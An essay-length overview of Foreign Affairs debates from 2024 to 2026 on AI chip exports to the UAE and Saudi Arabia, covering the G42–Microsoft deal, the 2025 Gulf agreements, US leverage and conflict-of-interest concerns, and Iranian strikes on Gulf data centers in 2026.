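# Foreign Affairs Essays on the Gulf States, Middle Powers and Sovereign AI

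## The Gulf's AI plans, the G42–Microsoft deal and the first essay, 2024

Between October 2024 and June 2026, the American journal *Foreign Affairs* ran a series of essays on the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and other countries that want a major role in artificial intelligence (AI) but cannot match the United States or China on their own. The essays discuss who should get the advanced chips that AI systems run on, where companies should put the data centers that house those chips, and what Washington should ask for in return. Their authors disagree on whether such deals make the United States safer.

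The Council on Foreign Relations, a private membership organization and think tank, has published *Foreign Affairs* since 1922. The magazine comes out in print every two months and adds articles to its website daily. It published George Kennan's public case for containing the Soviet Union in 1947 and Samuel Huntington's prediction of a "clash of civilizations" in 1993.

*Foreign Affairs* has a small but influential readership. The Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts its circulation at 222,000, with more than half of newsstand sales outside the United States. Recent authors include the president of Finland, the chancellor of Germany and three former US national security advisers. American opinion leaders ranked the magazine first for influence in a mid-2000s survey, as the Council publicized in *Foreign Affairs Again Ranked Most Influential*. People write for it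 hoping officials will read them, so the essays are best treated as policy advice that is often well informed but whose facts need checking elsewhere.

In the Council's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), Council president Michael Froman calls the magazine editorially independent. Dues and gifts from members, companies and foundations fund the Council, and corporate members get discounted advertising in the magazine.

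Most of the argument appears in five essays. The first was Sam Winter-Levy's *The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy* (October 2024), and the last was Aaron Bartnick's *Silicon Valley's Bad Bet on the Gulf* (June 2026).

| Date | Author | Essay | Author's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Winter-Levy | *The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy* | Fellow in technology and international affairs, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
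| December 2025 | Daniel Benaim | On that year's Gulf chip deals | Middle East Institute, Washington |
| February 2026 | Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht | *The AI Divide* | Winter-Levy as above |
| May 2026 | Daniel Benaim and Elisa Ewers | *The Gulf Still Needs America* | Benaim as above; Ewers is senior fellow for Middle East studies at the Council on Foreign Relations |
| June 2026 | Bartnick | *Silicon Valley's Bad Bet on the Gulf* | Center on Global Energy Policy, Columbia University |

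Ewers therefore works for the organization that publishes the magazine. In its notice of the December 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, the Middle East Institute says that it accepts donations, makes its donor list available and keeps sole control over what it publishes.

### Why the Gulf wants AI, and what it can offer

Saudi Arabia and the UAE grew rich on oil and gas, and both governments are planning for a fall in demand. Winter-Levy describes their AI programs as an attempt to turn oil wealth into a new economic model before that happens. Prestige is another motive, and GZERO Media's *Saudi Arabia plays host to AI world* describes the Saudi government's strong desire to be seen as a regional and global power in AI. Both monarchies also face Iran across the Gulf, which gives them reason to make themselves hard for Washington to abandon, and hosting American companies' data centers is one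 way to do that.

Neither country can design chips or build frontier models (the most capable AI models of their day) at the level of the two leaders, but both have money, energy and land. AGSI, a research institute that covers the Gulf Arab states, lists the region's main advantages as sovereign wealth fund capital and cheap energy, which matters because data centers use enormous amounts of power. AGSI also cites studies that rank the UAE first in the Arab world for "AI maturity" but 32nd of 109 countries globally, a more modest position than some of the grander claims suggest.

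American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and need what the Gulf has. Mohammed Soliman's primer for the Middle East Institute, *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (2026), calls Gulf demand an "external accelerator" for the American build-out. But Winter-Levy himself later disputed the need for Gulf energy in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (May 2025), written with Alasdair Phillips-Robins for *Foreign Policy*, a separate magazine from *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that the shortage of American power is largely a problem of permits, which regulators could fix, and that Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway have plenty of energy and are more reliable allies.

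Chips are the scarce input for AI. Companies train and run AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), and American companies design the best ones. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, explains why the Gulf could not simply buy chips elsewhere. Chinese factories had low yields on advanced chips, meaning that too few of the chips they made worked. China could not meet its own demand and was unlikely to export what it had. Winter-Levy warned that these market conditions, as of the end of 2024, might not last.

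The United States controls the supply of its top AI chips through export licenses, which are government permits to ship listed products to foreign buyers. The first broad rules on AI chips, issued in October 2022, were aimed at China. In October 2023, the Commerce Department extended the license requirement to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Officials worried about diversion, in which chips are passed to a buyer the license does not allow, and about Chinese companies renting the same computing power abroad. From then on, anyone who wanted to fill a Gulf data center with top American chips needed Washington's consent, and Washington could set conditions before giving it.

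### How Microsoft bought into G42

G42, founded in 2018, is the Abu Dhabi technology group through which the UAE runs much of its AI program. The country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, oversees it, a fact the Associated Press included in the opening sentence of *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). His role gives G42's promises some of the state's authority, but it also means the state's security services may be able to access whatever G42 holds.

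G42 also used Huawei hardware, owned stakes in Chinese companies and worked with Chinese technology firms, and American officials feared that China could get advanced US technology through it. Late in 2023, G42 announced that it was cutting those ties, selling its Chinese investments and moving to non-Chinese technology, as Middle East AI News recounts in *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. This was G42's main concession, and it came months before Microsoft invested, just after the new license rules had given Washington a hold over the company's chip supply.

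Microsoft and G42 announced their deal on April 16, 2024, in a joint release on PR Newswire, *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development* (2024). Microsoft would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The companies would also support a $1 billion fund for developers, and they had concluded what they called a first-of-its-kind Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement.

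G42 is unlikely to have needed the cash, since in the same year the UAE launched an investment firm for AI and semiconductors that could come to manage more than $100 billion. But G42 lacked a secure supply of American chips and a good reputation in Washington. Middle East AI News saw the board seat, held by Microsoft's most senior legal figure, as giving the US government some assurance that G42 was staying within the limits on China.

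Microsoft wanted new markets. Smith told Bloomberg, according to EnterpriseAM, that some countries had no real American data center presence, and that the partnership could bring cloud services and AI to the global south perhaps ten years sooner. Industry sources told Winter-Levy that the deal would get American technology into emerging markets before Chinese companies could entrench themselves there. According to Lionel Lim's Fortune report *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (2024), the White House liked the deal because it pushed Huawei out.

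The assurance agreement is between Microsoft and G42, although its name suggests a treaty. The American and Emirati governments consulted closely on the text but are not parties to it. According to the companies' release, both companies undertook to follow best practices for developing and deploying AI securely, to raise the security and compliance standards of the infrastructure they run together, and to obey US and international law on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity.

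The agreement adds little to Microsoft's legal obligations, since an American company has to obey American law anyway. G42 gave up more, because US export rules apply to an American chip wherever it goes but do not require a foreign company to run its business by American trade and security law. G42 accepted something close to that by contract. Microsoft calls the agreement binding, but it binds the two companies only to each other, and Microsoft, which is best placed to complain of a breach, has invested $1.5 billion in G42 and hopes to expand with it. The US government's own leverage over G42 is still its power to refuse a license for the next shipment.

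Winter-Levy reports that influential Republican voices on national security in Congress had "major reservations" about Microsoft's decision to build data centers in the UAE. Members of both parties were also backing bills at the time to keep American AI away from China, and the UAE's long-standing ties to China made data centers there an obvious target for the same suspicion.

The licenses came slowly. Washington and Abu Dhabi kept negotiating terms after the announcement, and Microsoft complained repeatedly about the wait for permission to ship components. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Chinese officials were citing the delay as proof that the United States was an arrogant and unreliable partner. The sources had an interest in saying this, but their complaint points to a real drawback of bargaining over each shipment, because the buyer had already done what Washington asked and was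 still waiting.

The evidence that G42 kept its word is limited. Winter-Levy had interviewed people in Abu Dhabi, but still wrote in December 2024 that G42 had "reportedly" sold its Chinese holdings and removed its Huawei equipment. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged as the newest battleground* (2026) quotes a Gulf executive who insists that the firm's technology now relies on American and allied partners, but the article calls the reversal fragile. It notes that Huawei equipment is still used in 5G phone networks in the region and that software from the Chinese firm SenseTime still runs in smart-city systems. Neither fact amounts to a breach by G42, because its agreement with Microsoft covers the company, not the region's infrastructure.

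### "The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy"

Winter-Levy's October 2024 essay opens at the third Global AI Summit, held in Riyadh in September 2024, five months after the Microsoft deal. Dancers wave fluorescent bars, green computer code rains down a screen, and a narrator hails AI as a transcendent being. A digital figure named Artificial Superintelligence One then approaches a young boy, and they sing John Lennon's "Imagine." A reporter for the business publication MEED also noted the performance in *Riyadh AI goals require colossal mindset and capital shift* (2024) and called the song provocative, which seems fair because its lyrics imagine a world without religion.

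American and Chinese companies both pitched their products at the summit. Both also announced memorandums of understanding with the Saudi government, which saw no need to choose one country's companies over the other's.

Winter-Levy writes that Saudi Arabia planned a $40 billion fund for AI and had opened startup accelerators to draw programmers to Riyadh. The UAE had founded the world's first AI university in 2019, and its number of AI workers had quadrupled since 2021, by its government's count. It had also released open-source language models that it claimed could rival those of Google and Meta, and it had the new investment firm with a possible $100 billion. Much of this list is plans and the governments' own figures, but the sums explain why American AI companies, short of capital and energy, found the two states "tantalizing partners."

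Winter-Levy writes that some policymakers in Washington saw a once-in-a-generation chance to offer the Gulf states American computing power in exchange for moving away from China and strengthening the coalition against Iran. This hope is central to the essay, and the G42 deal was the best evidence for it, because a company close to the Emirati state had wanted American chips badly enough to give up its Chinese suppliers.

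Research published a year later by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) casts doubt on the larger version of that hope. According to this research, Gulf leaders accept close security ties with the United States for now and want deeper economic ties with China for the foreseeable future, and chip deals will not change this. China's weight in the world economy drives its ties with the Gulf. If that is right, the United States can use such deals to secure specific acts, such as the removal of a supplier's equipment, but should not expect them to change Gulf leaders' outlook. G42's record fits this narrower reading quite well.

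### The risks, and the terms on offer

Winter-Levy set out the fuller argument in *The AI Export Dilemma* in December 2024, after dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials, including some in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. The paper sorts American thinking into three strategies, which are control, diffusion and leverage. Benaim later popularized a simpler split between "chip hawks" and "diffusers."

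Supporters of control want to keep the most advanced chips and models within a small group of close allies, which would exclude both Gulf states. They argue that a host government with physical access to a data center could much more easily steal model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and took sensitive information, even though they were operating abroad. They also argue that Chinese spies could work more easily in the Gulf than in the United States, because the Gulf states do less to catch insiders who leak.

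A host government might also seize a data center if AI becomes as valuable as some forecasters expect. Winter-Levy's parallels are Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 and the nationalization of Western oil interests by Iran and Saudi Arabia, which the paper places in the 1950s. Saudi Arabia's nationalization came decades later. Riyadh won a half share of oil profits in 1950 and bought out Aramco's American owners in stages between 1973 and 1980. That slower history may be the better warning, because a host can keep reopening the terms of a deal without ever seizing anything.

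Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 memo shaped this camp, asked whether Americans wanted the infrastructure of the next Manhattan Project under "some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship." Control also appeals to people who worry about AI safety, because two countries racing each other already have reasons to cut corners on testing, and chip exports could add a third or fourth country to the race.

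Supporters of diffusion answer that withholding chips loses the United States customers and gives others a reason to build substitutes. American limits on satellite exports may have had this effect on foreign space industries. Saudi Arabia, facing chip restrictions, was expanding joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime. China may also become a serious rival sooner than the quality of its best chips suggests, because running a trained model, known as inference, can require fewer top-end chips than training one. A government that cannot get an American data center in its own country may prefer a Chinese one there to renting computing power from abroad.

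Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will transform military and economic power. If it does so within a few years, even a short lead is valuable enough to justify the lost sales. If AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, whose technology the world builds on matters more. Winter-Levy does not try to settle the question of timing, which no evidence about the Gulf could resolve.

The middle course is to use chips as leverage by selling them with conditions. In the narrow version, the conditions all concern AI. A buyer might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights against theft, check who is renting its computing power, and keep a registry showing that its chips are still where the license says they should be. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI favor terms like these. The wide version adds concessions outside AI, such as distance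 from Huawei, an end to joint exercises with the Chinese military, basing rights, or votes at the United Nations.

Both versions depend on Washington knowing what its chips are worth. If it asks for too little, it gives away a strategic technology for small favors, and if it asks for too much, the buyer turns to China. Published limits for each country would also cause offense, since they would work as what one industry source called a "trustometer." The paper endorses none of the three strategies, but it classes the Biden administration's dealings with the UAE as leverage. Five months later, in the *Foreign Policy* essay, Winter-Levy and Phillips-Robins opposed putting American AI in the Gulf. They added the commercial objection that AI companies were already competing for every chip they could find, so sending chips to the Gulf would leave fewer for American developers.

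### What the G42 deal covers

The deal does the most to reduce the risk from Chinese equipment. If G42 has removed its Huawei hardware, as reports suggest, the United States has closed one route for spying or leaks without giving up its control over export licenses. To prevent diversion of the chips, the deal relies on a contractual promise, a Microsoft executive on G42's board and the threat of withholding further chips. That threat is strongest while G42 is waiting for deliveries and weakens as the chips arrive in Abu Dhabi. It would weaken further if Chinese suppliers became a workable alternative.

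Good security practice can make theft by the host state harder, but a compliance framework is little use if the government decides to seize the building. Microsoft and G42 cannot limit the Emirati government's powers by contract, and the official who oversees G42 is also the country's national security adviser.

The G42–Microsoft deal does not cover Saudi Arabia. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company launched in 2025, chooses its American partners deal by deal. It also notes that Huawei keeps its role in the 5G network of the Saudi operator STC, although Washington has pressed Riyadh about Huawei since 2019. When the United States later approved chip exports to Saudi Arabia, it attached security and reporting requirements but did not insist on the kind of break with Chinese technology that G42 had made before Microsoft invested.

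## The 2025 chip and data-center agreements and the case for conditions

The agreements that President Trump announced on his Gulf tour in May 2025 involved governments, whereas the G42–Microsoft deal was one company's investment in another. The agreements also involved far more chips. To allow them, Trump first dropped a rule that the Biden administration had issued in January.

That rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other adversaries could buy almost none. Saudi Arabia and the UAE fell into the large middle tier, where each country could import computing power equal to about 50,000 H100s, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022, over three years. Approved companies had separate, larger allowances. Even the American cloud companies with the best security standing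 could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

Powers writes in *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) that the administration rescinded the framework on the day Trump landed in Riyadh, though "rescinded" slightly overstates the change. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the worldwide license requirement is still in the regulations, but the Commerce Department does not enforce it for most countries. The department continued to enforce it for both Gulf states, which had needed licenses since 2023. The rollback therefore removed the caps, but Gulf buyers still needed licenses. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* credits the rollback with making the chip sales possible, which is accurate only for the size of the sales.

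### What the governments agreed

The centerpiece of the agreements is a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 builds the campus and runs it with American companies. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments promised better "know-your-customer" checks on who rents the machines. Only the big American cloud companies and other approved providers may use the computing power.

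Press reports at the time put the chip figure at 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, of which a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE. Phenomenal World (2026), the journal that published Powers's article, describes this as permission already given and identifies the chips as H100s. If they were H100s, the agreement would be much less valuable, because Washington has since licensed far newer models. Karen Freifeld's Reuters report, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026), more safely describes it as a preliminary agreement for "hundreds of thousands" of chips.

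In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years, and Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion, later raised to almost $1 trillion. These totals cover every industry and are not a schedule of payments. In its 2026 rule, the Commerce Department values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, which looks closer to the amount pledged than to the amount already spent.

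### What exists by late 2026

Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster, is the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. Construction began in 2025, and G42 has poured 100,000 cubic meters of concrete, according to the Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration*. The first 200 megawatts (MW) were due in 2026. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave that date in late October, and IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described them in mid-November as "supposed to be live this year." Reuters' sources say that the UAE will probably spread the campus's other 4 GW over several sites because of the Iranian attacks, while G42 maintains that work is going as planned.

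Microsoft, which has its own data centers in the UAE, got chips sooner. It disclosed in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there, an older Nvidia chip, and had new licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more.

That same month, the Commerce Department approved the first big licenses for Gulf-owned companies, allowing G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, then Nvidia's top product. In July 2026, it stopped requiring licenses for many Emirati buyers. The UAE government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can now receive advanced AI chips without a license, and so can Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI for their operations in the country. As Freifeld points out, the UAE is the only country in its new export-control group that does not belong to the multilateral control regimes.

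The two Emirati companies must apply to keep their exemption if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. The rule's preamble does not explain what becoming a US company would involve. In *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, the law firm Steptoe interprets the approval as expiring automatically on that date unless the department acts.

Saudi Arabia got no such exemption, and Humain is further from its targets. Humain wants more than 6 GW of computing capacity, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report on Gulf data centers during the war. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, were serving customers there by September, with up to 250 MW more planned from 2027.

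In November, Humain signed loans worth up to $667 million with a Saudi state fund (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). The smaller loan pays for chips for about 25 MW, and the larger one pays for substations and power lines that could eventually serve 1 GW (Nexithon Technologies, *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs*, 2026). 25 MW is tiny compared with 6 GW, but a grid connection can take longer to get than chips.

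The promised money is also arriving in stages. Gulf funds were reportedly in talks in November 2026 to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

### How much power would 500,000 chips need?

In October 2026, Humain announced an expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 MW for about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the surrounding equipment. At that rate, 500,000 chips would need roughly 1.56 GW.

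One year's allotment would therefore exceed the capacity of Stargate UAE. The full 5 GW campus would hold about 1.6 million chips, or a little over three years of deliveries. If Humain's figure excludes cooling, adding 30 percent for it raises the yearly need to about 2 GW. The estimate also assumes current-generation chips, and later ones may draw more power.

The first 200 MW has room for only about 64,000 chips, and G42's November 2025 license would fill a little over half of that. So the 500,000 figure is best read as a ceiling that the UAE cannot come near until it has built much more. Power could also become a constraint, since the campus at full size could use power equal to up to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

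### "Compute Is the New Oil"

Daniel Benaim, who handled Arabian Peninsula affairs at the State Department under Biden, published *Compute Is the New Oil* in December 2025, when many of the chips still needed Commerce Department approval. He supports the deals but worries about their terms.

The essay starts by explaining how the Gulf states returned to American suppliers. After Saudi security services killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, some Silicon Valley companies hesitated to work with Gulf governments, and Chinese companies moved in with cheap bundles of 5G and cloud services. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed that the United States was ahead in AI. The following year, Washington required chip buyers to distance themselves from Huawei and similar companies. Benaim concludes that the Gulf states respond to conditions when they want the product badly enough, citing G42's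 removal of its Huawei equipment.

Benaim describes two camps in Washington, which roughly match Winter-Levy's supporters of control and of diffusion. "Chip hawks" would sell advanced chips only to close allies and to American companies abroad. "Diffusers" want other countries to build on American technology and worry more about overregulation than about chip theft. Trump's deals were a big win for the diffusers, though Benaim notes that the Biden administration had started the talks.

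Benaim sides with the diffusers on the main question, judging that the benefits outweigh "mostly manageable risks." The Gulf has capital and fewer delays over power and permits. Emirati investors already have networks in Africa, where American technology companies rarely go alone and a cheaper Chinese product may be good enough. The deals might also displace China as the region's main technology partner. The argument about Africa is the most distinctive, but it depends on Gulf companies finding customers for the new computing capacity, and Benaim lists the difficulty of doing so among the obstacles.

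The benefits come with conditions:

- Buyers must keep sensitive American technology away from the hardware and employees of companies such as Huawei.
- Gulf data centers must watch for suspicious cloud use and report it as urgently as American ones do. This deals with remote access, where a sanctioned customer rents computing power over the internet, perhaps through a front company, and never touches a chip.
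- Washington may ask partners to give up AI cooperation with its rivals on dual-use technology, such as drones and satellites, but only in narrow areas that both sides clearly understand.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that polices chip exports, must grow.
- The United States must build more data centers and power plants at home, and the Gulf states must deliver the investment they promised.
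- Officials should publish the details of the deals widely.

The first condition is already partly law. The bureau confirmed in May 2026 that a Chinese-owned company needs a license for these chips wherever it is, including in the UAE, as Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* explains. There is less evidence of progress on cloud reporting. The preamble to the July 2026 rule contains no duty to report suspicious customers, although Washington may have secured one in unpublished terms.

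On staffing, the Commerce Department asked Congress to raise the bureau's 2026 budget from $171 million to $303 million, and the American Security Project urged Congress to approve the full amount or close to it. Extra staff would matter more under the new rule because officials who no longer review a sale in advance have to find any misuse afterwards.

Benaim is least convincing on domestic repression. He accepts that Gulf governments might use AI against their own people, but says they do not need to own the best chips to do it. That is true, since they could rent the computing power. But it also means hardware controls would not stop the abuse, and none of the conditions deals with it.

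### The case against offshoring

Seven months before Benaim's essay, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued the opposite in *Foreign Policy*. They said the Gulf was offering too little for chips that were already scarce in the United States, and compared a Gulf chip deal to Russia's sale of Alaska for about two cents an acre.

Selling only to American operators in the region would not solve this. Once one AI developer takes cheap Gulf energy and capital, its competitors feel pressure to follow, and the industry moves abroad. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of Humain's recent 84 MW order are for an unnamed American customer. This fits the pattern, but the customer might not otherwise have built in the United States.

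Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also saw no need to hurry, since China had no advanced chips to spare and the Gulf had no better supplier. They also distrusted the host governments. Both had spied on American citizens, and the Emirati air force had trained with China's in Xinjiang. They found it telling that Beijing did not protest when G42 dropped Huawei, since it usually does when a country shuns Chinese technology. Beijing's silence is weak evidence of a secret understanding, but the larger point does not depend on it. A country that keeps its most valuable machines under an autocratic government has to care what that government wants, as the United States learned with oil.

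They would still have accepted a deal. American companies could build some data centers with local partners but would keep their largest and most advanced operations elsewhere. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. The Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and chipmaking, pass their own export-control laws and let American officials verify how they used the technology.

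Benaim asks for much of this too, and the two essays differ mainly over the number of chips. G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year is hard to reconcile with a limit of one generation behind. When Elon Musk's xAI opened one of the world's largest training clusters in 2024, it used 100,000 H100s, which are much weaker than the chips G42 would get.

The administration replies that the buyers are reliable and that American technology should spread. In its July 2026 rule, it refers to "secure access by trusted entities" and calls the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic trade. Its wider aim, according to its AI Action Plan, is for allies to adopt "American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards." Yaphe, in *Building an AI Alliance in the Middle East*, quotes that line and objects that selling equipment does not create an alliance. On scarcity, the rule states that the exports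 will go ahead "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout," but its preamble gives no supporting figures.

### Does Washington keep its leverage?

Benaim's conditions depend on Washington's ability to punish a breach. He argues that the United States can do so by stopping the next shipment, since AI chips need replacing every few years, but that it should do this only as a last resort.

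A cutoff would punish a buyer slowly, because chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working and lose value only gradually as better ones appeared elsewhere. If a buyer let a Chinese military lab rent its machines for six months, the harm would be done long before the chips became outdated.

The campus's planned growth gives Washington more leverage than its need for replacement chips does. The first 200 MW are only 4 percent of the planned campus, so nearly all the chips it needs are still to come, and the host has good reason to comply with U.S. conditions to get them. This leverage will weaken as the campus fills up, and Washington will then have to rely more on the need for replacements, the source of leverage Benaim describes.

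The threat of a cutoff must also be believable, but a cutoff would hurt the United States too. American companies are due to operate most of the chips in the UAE, and OpenAI may soon depend more heavily on Gulf money. Washington also relies on the UAE against Iran. Officials might tolerate a fairly serious breach rather than risk these interests.

The July 2026 rule makes a cutoff harder still. Under the old system, officials could apply pressure by doing nothing, as G42 and Microsoft found during their long wait in 2024. Now approved buyers get the chips unless Washington acts to stop them. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration. The April 2027 deadline gives the administration one more chance to set terms for G42. Humain still has to apply for licenses, so Washington now has more control over the Saudi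 company than over the Emirati one.

### Chips for China and the argument about leaks

On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of some advanced chips to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, but it now reviews them case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the amount that American customers have bought. An independent American lab must test the chips, and the seller must show that the sale will not delay American orders. Applicants must also list remote users based in, or with owners in, China, Iran, Russia and several other countries.

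The decision badly weakens the case against selling chips of this class to the Gulf. Refusing to sell H200s to Abu Dhabi for fear that they might reach China makes little sense when Chinese buyers can apply for them. American diplomats will also find it harder to tell Gulf companies to avoid Chinese customers when Nvidia is trying to sell to them.

Benaim answers, correctly, that the chips bound for the Gulf are more powerful. The GB300 is well above the January limits, so China still cannot buy it legally. That makes a Gulf data center full of GB300s more attractive to Chinese users, especially through remote access, because an inspector would find no chips missing. The decision therefore shifts the leakage problem to the newest chips, where Benaim's cloud-reporting condition matters most.

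Oddly, a Chinese company can now get case-by-case review for H200s in China but still faces a presumption of denial if it wants them for a data center in the UAE. The published terms for selling to China are in some ways stricter than those for the UAE. They require lab tests, a volume cap and a list of remote users, none of which the preamble to the July rule requires.

### Private profits and public terms

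Benaim warns that the deals could lose public support in the United States. Officials negotiated them quickly and in private, while relatives of top US officials were making money from real estate and cryptocurrency deals with Gulf countries. If Americans think the agreements are compromised, a later administration may not keep them.

The July 2026 rule made this concern more pressing. Under it, the Commerce Department will "favorably review" license applications for MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had paid for a $2 billion stake in the crypto exchange Binance with USD1, a digital coin pegged to the dollar. World Liberty Financial, a company tied to the Trump family, issues the coin. Issuers of such coins typically keep the dollars that customers pay in and earn interest on them. At 4 percent interest, $2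 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in use.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, also says that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty. None of this proves that anyone traded chips for money, and the administration had strategic reasons to favor the UAE. But the department issued the rule without public comment, as export control law allows, and put it into effect four days before publishing it in the Federal Register. Warren has called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

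## The 2026 attacks on Gulf data centers and the dispute that followed

Benaim's conditions for the 2025 deals covered leaks to China, staffing and secrecy, but not air defense. About three months after Benaim's essay came out, Iranian drones hit American data centers in the Gulf.

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at all six Gulf Arab monarchies. Early on March 1, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE. AWS is the world's leading cloud provider. One of its sites in Bahrain was also damaged. Press accounts differ on which buildings were hit directly. Amazon said on March 2 that drones had "directly struck" the two UAE sites and landed close to the Bahrain one, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026).

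The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. People in the region lost banking, payment, ride-hailing and food-delivery services. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* suggests that this may have been the first time a country targeted data centers in a war. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude model on AWS but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work.

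AWS expects individual data centers to fail, so it groups them into regions with at least three separate zones each, where one zone can take over from another. But the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometers of each other, as Chan (2026) explains in *Iran’s revenge*, and Iranian drones can fly much farther than that. The drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE. Backups in Bahrain did not help, because that region failed too. AWS told customers to move their workloads to the United States, Europe or Asia.

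Iran then threatened further attacks. In mid-March, Iran's Tasnim news agency listed about 30 sites of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia as "new targets," Desmarais (2026) reported. Tasnim has ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's military. On March 31, the IRGC itself threatened 18 companies, including G42, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026).

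The next day, an Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain, according to a Financial Times source cited in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but did not name the company.

A cease-fire on April 8 stopped most of the fighting, but Amazon's repairs had barely begun. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted on April 30. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that on September 15 Amazon gave up trying to restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already restarted elsewhere from backups. Amazon is replacing the damaged equipment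 but has not said when the services will return.

### Security since the cease-fire

The cease-fire has held poorly. In early July, the United States struck Iran after attacks on tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, and the IRGC said it had targeted American military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait in response (Al-Monitor's *Iran targets sites in Bahrain, Kuwait after wave of US strikes* (2026)). In August, the UAE reported an Iranian missile attack on its ships and suspended all trade with Iran. Before that, Iran had not aimed missiles at the UAE since May, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE Halts All Trade, Financial Dealings with Iran after Attack* (2026).

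In early December, the United States was still destroying Iranian mine-laying drones in the Strait of Hormuz, as Pavithran, Menon and colleagues (2026) report in *US destroys another Iranian sea drone in Hormuz, CENTCOM says*. Talks with Iran had stalled, and the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, were targeting Riyadh, where Humain has its headquarters.

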